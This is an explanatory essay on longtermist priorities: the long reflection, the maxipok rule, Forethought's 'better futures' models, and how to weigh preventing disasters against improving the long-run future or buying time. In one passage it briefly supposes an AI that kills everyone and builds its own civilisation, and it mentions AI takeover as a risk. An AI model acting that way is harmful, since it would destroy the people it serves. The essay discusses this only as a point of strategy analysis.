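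A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the dispute is really about values. Hanson doesn't much mind if the future contains little of what people care about today, so he sees the drawbacks of a long reflection without its main benefit. That may explain why he dislikes the idea so much, but someone who cares deeply about present human values could still fear a permanent world government.

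### How long would it take?

A shorter reflection would avoid many of these problems. With a 0.1% yearly chance of capture by tyrants, 10,000 years of reflection would almost certainly end in capture. To keep the risk below 10% over that time, the yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 95,000.

MacAskill now thinks it unwise to assume that a viatopia must last a long time, because superintelligence could do a vast amount of thinking quickly. But people might need time to absorb what it found. Stefan Torges subtitled a November 2026 essay for Forethought "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." A superintelligence could perhaps write the best possible book of moral philosophy in an afternoon, but people might still spend decades arguing over it.

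*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic. It describes people as bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and bad at noticing how bad they are. On this view, people shouldn't build powerful AI until they have fixed their own flaws, a long process that might fail. Someone who accepts this needs a much more durable safe state than someone who expects AI to do most of the thinking, and so has more reason to fear capture.

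### Is viatopia too vague?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether viatopia was "slightly vacuous". Telling people to reach a state from which they will probably reach a good future doesn't sound like much help. MacAskill agreed that it wasn't "the most substantive thing" and called it a framework for organising people's thoughts, but he said it does rule some things out. A utopian might give an AI a favourite moral theory and put it in charge of the world, which a viatopian should reject. Someone who only wanted to solve urgent problems might rush to superintelligence because it could cure diseases, and a viatopian should be wary of that.

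MacAskill also says that aiming for viatopia is a reason to spread power widely. But that conclusion comes mostly from his views about rulers, and someone who trusted a particular ruler to reflect well could use the same definition to defend a dictatorship. The concept also leaves open whether to pause, since someone could accept every item on his list and want an immediate pause. MacAskill told Wiblin that the pause campaigns he had seen seemed counterproductive, though he supports tracking computing power and preparing to stop if alarming evidence appears.

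The concept needs detail about institutions, which MacAskill has started to supply. Within three weeks of the viatopia essay, he had published others on an international project to develop AGI, on world government, and on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's list of his work, *William MacAskill*.

### Would drift or competition wear it down?

Even a well-designed arrangement might slowly decay. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that today's values might be due to luck. If moral change is a random walk, a thousand years of reflection could carry people back towards something worse. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't generally random, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he admitted that this influence is weak. A long reflection is meant to give good arguments time to work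 before anyone locks in a set of values. It will succeed only if opposing forces, such as propaganda, don't influence people more.

Competition could be one of those forces, since groups that care only about growth might crowd out kinder ones. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to doubt this. If people can give AI any goal, and AIs with different goals are equally good at practical tasks, kind values need not be a handicap. An AI with the goal of a kind world could grow as fast as its rivals and be kind later. But this reply works only for groups that can postpone kindness, not for those helping people who need care now.

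A single dominant coalition could protect slower groups from their competitors, but only by becoming so powerful that it might lock in its own values. MacAskill would rather keep many groups and let them trade. People who care most about the Earth could look after it, while utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible could settle distant stars. Both might get 99.99% of what they want without first agreeing on ethics. Trade would help less if two groups of utilitarians disagreed about what happiness is, because both would want the same stars.

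Trade also rewards threats. If people who care about animals pay farmers to close their factory farms, someone else can threaten to open an even crueller farm unless those people pay again. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this kind of extortion is his biggest worry about spreading power widely, and that designing a system that doesn't reward it will still take substantial work.

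## How should effort be divided between the next disaster and the long run?

The people who design institutions for a distant future could be working to prevent the next engineered plague instead. The simple case for stopping the plague first is that nobody will reflect on their values or settle the stars if everyone dies. If people survive, their successors can deal with later problems, and will probably be richer, know more and have better AI to help them. But they can't prevent an earlier disaster.

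Near dangers are also easier to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years on a distant threat may find that it was the wrong threat, or that other people would have dealt with it anyway. Ord (2014) calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He suggests that specific research on a danger decades away could be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later.

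Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years with safety work for AI that arrives twenty to seventy years from now. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumes, the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra hour is therefore worth less if the problem will get a lot of work anyway. The value of an hour on early AI, relative to an hour on late AI, is

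(relative likelihood) × (relative usefulness of work done today) × (how many times more work the late problem will get).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to about 3, so they estimated that work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though they thought late AI was much more likely.

A second version of the model reversed the result. If today's work attracts more workers, so that effort on both problems keeps growing exponentially, the comparison depends on how much work each has already had. The median guess was that late AI had received three times as much, which made work on it about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two versions.

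Those guesses are now eleven years old. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which makes early AI at least as likely as late AI. Changing only the first number, from 0.22 to 1, makes work on early AI 15 times as valuable in the first version and three times as valuable in the second.

### The maxipok rule

Bostrom formalised the priority on survival as the maxipok rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb at best.

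Maxipok is the rule of maximizing the chance that existential catastrophe never happens, so following it doesn't necessarily mean putting the next disaster first. In the four-state model, a twenty-year halt followed by a return to the same danger doesn't change that chance, so maxipok gives no reason to pursue one. Permanent dictatorship also counts as an existential catastrophe, so under maxipok, preventing it matters as much as preventing extinction.

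But maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equally good. If one future achieves 60% of what it could and another achieves nearly all of it, both are OK, and someone following the rule would make no effort to get the better one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this can lead to harmful decisions.

In its main example, small terrorist groups can now kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. Governments could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government. But this would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable.

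Forethought splits the effect of any action into two parts:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀),

where *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it, and the numbers 0 and 1 stand for without and with the action. Let the future be worth 100 without a world government, and suppose there are no other risks. The first part is then a gain of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the second is a loss of 5. The world government makes things worse by 4, although maxipok favours it. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

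### Are most futures either excellent or worthless?

Maxipok would still give the right answers if nobody could do much to change the value of an OK future. This relies on an assumption Forethought calls "Dichotomy", which is that possible futures cluster around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move the future out of these clusters. If that were true, a world government could not, for example, make the future permanently 5% worse.

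Bostrom believes something like this because he thinks many fairly good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", much as a planet's gravity pulls in anything that comes close enough. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than other good uses, which would make any future that missed it close to worthless by comparison. Forethought finds the evidence mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But in informal polls, people have generally refused to accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

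Even if the best use of resources is that much better, different groups may divide up the universe. If the groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of the stars, the future will have roughly 30% of its possible value. Raising their share to 31% would be an enormous gain, but it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of Forethought's argument, replied that dividing the universe among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy, because the differences between groups would average out. Most futures would then be about equally good, and the priority would be to survive until the division. This is right if the groups develop independently, but an early decision that affects all of them, such as a law on the rights of digital minds, can still change the average.

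Forethought also argues that nobody should be very confident in Dichotomy. In the world government example, creating the government gains 1 if Dichotomy is true and loses 4 if it is false, so governments would need to be more than 80% sure of Dichotomy to go ahead. This assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. Someone could give Dichotomy extra weight by arguing that the best futures are far better if it is true. Forethought objects that this reasoning could go on indefinitely, because people can always imagine a theory with higher stakes and let it decide everything.

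In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt defended a weaker version of Dichotomy. He suspects that most harmful things that could become locked in would leave the future less than a tenth as good. If so, they would be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would already cover most of the work that Forethought wants to add. He also thinks a rule of thumb can't be true or false, so people should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules.

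Another commenter pointed out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. That is a good reason for rival governments to use the rule. The rule is less helpful with a measure like the world government, which would prevent one catastrophe but also do permanent harm.

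### Would everything else wash out?

Someone who rejects Dichotomy could still defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Empires and ideologies have always faded, so a world war or a tyranny might make no difference a million years from now.

Forethought points out that this argument would justify a different rule. If nothing short of extinction has a lasting effect, people should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would count as such a descendant, so aligning AI would no longer be a priority, which few followers of maxipok would accept.

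Forethought also thinks that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and settling other star systems could make a distribution of power permanent. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to claim them might keep them for good. An attacker would have to hit targets light years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

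Even an ordinary disaster might have a permanent effect. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* describes standard economic models in which the number of children people have depends on capital per worker, not on the size of the economy. In these models, if a war destroyed a tenth of both the population and the capital, that ratio would be unchanged, and the population would stay a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. The result is fragile, since the population recovers in a Malthusian model, but it shows that we need evidence before assuming recovery.

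### Surviving and flourishing

If people can improve the future without preventing a catastrophe, the next question is how much they could gain. In the model of MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the expected value of the future is

(chance of surviving this century) × (value of the future if people survive).

The second factor, which MacAskill calls flourishing, is the value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the best feasible future. As an illustration, he uses an 80% chance of survival and 10% flourishing, which gives an expected value of 8% (80% × 10%). Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, and so would raising flourishing to 12.5%. Raising flourishing to 100% would bring the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, which is 36 times the gain from making survival certain.

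The result depends heavily on the two estimates.

| Chance of survival | Flourishing | Flourishing needed to match removing all risk | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.01% | 9,801 times |
| 95% | 5% | 5.3% | 361 times |
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 77% | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 50% | Impossible | One quarter |

MacAskill and his colleagues consider the first four rows reasonable. The last row represents someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and for whom survival is still the larger problem.

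People may not naturally multiply the chances of surviving separate risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked volunteers to divide a budget among several independent existential risks, and found that they spread the money too evenly. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%. The effect is modest when every risk is below about 10%.

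### What the model leaves out

The full model has a third factor, the chance of surviving later centuries, which Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats as fixed. But existential security would change this chance. If it were 40%, raising it to 50% would be worth as much as removing all the risk in this century. If it were close to zero, preventing a catastrophe now would achieve little in the long run, as Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

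A footnote in MacAskill's series suggests that including survival in later centuries would strengthen the case for flourishing, because the work that protects those centuries resembles the work that makes them better. That may be true of building good institutions, but it is less true of a permanent ban on dangerous biology, which could protect later centuries without otherwise improving them.

The basic model also treats survival and flourishing as independent. Forethought illustrates the problem with a world that is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% flourishing, or badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% flourishing. The averages are 20% and 10%, as in the basic model. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save has an average value of 1.9%, so saving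 it is worth about a fifth of what the basic model suggests.

Here too, the model defines "surviving" broadly. A tyranny or an AI takeover counts as surviving if the future keeps more than 0.1% of its possible value. Most people would call a permanent loss of 95% of the future's value an existential catastrophe, so some of the work the model classifies as flourishing is ordinary existential risk reduction.

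### Can anyone do much about flourishing?

MacAskill says the best argument against his view is that work on flourishing may not be very tractable. People already want to avoid dying, but there is no comparable demand for good rules about distant galaxies. From the amounts Americans pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, Forethought calculates that the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of everyone there dying by 0.1 percentage points.

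Work on survival also often needs less cooperation. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment, but rules for space or AI rights need many governments to agree. Building a new field also takes years, and superintelligence might arrive first.

MacAskill therefore claims only that flourishing and survival are roughly comparable priorities. Forethought's rough estimates, though, are that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these make the next unit of effort 10 to 1,000 times as valuable when spent on flourishing. Anyone who trusted these estimates would move most people out of survival work, so MacAskill's caution reflects how uncertain the estimates are.

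Work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do it. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says the case for long-run work "stands or falls" with what people can do, and it describes its proposals as only potential actions. Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* lists several of them, including preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying the use of resources in space, making international commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the intelligence explosion. People who care mainly about survival would support several of these, so they may disagree with advocates of long-run work more about the reasons for acting than about what to do.

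### Preventing, delaying and improving

A government or a charity can try to prevent a particular disaster, buy time, or improve the chance that the danger eventually ends well. To compare these, let *e* be the chance of a particular disaster this year, and let *h* be the chance of eventually reaching security if the world gets past it. The overall chance of security is

(1 − *e*) × *h*.

Work against the disaster lowers *e*, while research on alignment or better institutions can raise *h*. Buying time changes neither by itself. But if other people's work raises *h* by *g* during each year of a halt, an extra year adds (1 − *e*) × *g*.

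Suppose a large grant could cut *e* by two percentage points, raise *h* by one point, or extend a halt by six months. The table shows how many points each use would add to the overall chance of security. Except where a row lists a different value, *e* is 10%, *h* is 50% and *g* is one point a year.

| Situation | Prevent the disaster | Improve the odds afterwards | Buy six months |
|---|---|---|---|
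| Starting assumptions | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The disaster is 60% likely | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The odds afterwards are only 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Research adds four points a year | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Nobody uses the halt | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Preventing the next disaster is best when it is very likely, because otherwise the other work will probably go to waste. Improving the odds of a good long-run future is best when the world would probably fail later even if it avoided that disaster. Buying time is best when a lot of useful research is under way and needs longer to finish.

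The value of a pause therefore depends on how many people are using it. If twenty research teams are working during a three-year pause, another year adds twenty team-years of research, while another team adds only three. If only three teams are working during a twenty-year pause, another team adds more than another year. A campaigner who wins a longer pause and a researcher who uses it make each other's work more valuable.

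Extra teams can't always replace extra years, because some research has to happen in order. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He also points out that early work can multiply later work. An hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of labour in later decades, if the danger doesn't arrive first.

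More time doesn't always improve the future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI automates all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if there is no AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, mainly because power is less likely to become extremely concentrated. But it estimates that the 2035 future is worth 55% to 90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by 2045.

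These estimates rest on uncertain political judgements, and they may not apply to a deliberate halt. In Forethought's later scenarios, AI arrives late partly because it is hard to build, and that difficulty also slows the final transition. If governments held back AI that was easy to build, the transition could still be very fast once they lifted the halt.

Nobody knows which of these worlds we are in, so the community as a whole should do several kinds of work at once. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but worries that people who work on AI risk may already be focusing too much on that possibility. A book takes about five years to have much effect and a new research field can take longer, but both could be very valuable if there is time.

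### The danger of demanding a complete solution

People who believe only lasting safety matters may neglect useful measures that fall short of it. Arbital's demand for a clear path to victory is reasonable for a whole strategy, but hardly any single project would meet it.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 30%, and five independent measures would each cut it by a fifth. None would come close to solving the problem alone, but together they would reduce the risk to about 10%. A funder who supported only measures that at least halved the risk would reject all five. Protective equipment, bunkers and ultraviolet lamps that sterilise the air may be measures of this kind, since none of them would end the danger from engineered plagues.

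Partial measures can also improve the final odds without bringing a solution closer. In the four-state model, any cut in the yearly risk of catastrophe improves those odds if it lasts until the danger ends.

When time is short, solving part of a problem may be the only realistic aim. Cotton-Barratt suggests that researchers preparing for AI to arrive early might make assumptions about what kind it will be. They would then have solved some cases, even if a more general approach would have been better with more time.

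Insisting on a complete solution can lead people to choose a worse one. The strong world government would remove all the risk from bioterrorism but leave a future worth 95. Suppose an inspection agency would remove half the risk and make the future 0.1% less valuable. The expected value would then be about 99.4, compared with 99 from doing nothing and 95 from the world government.
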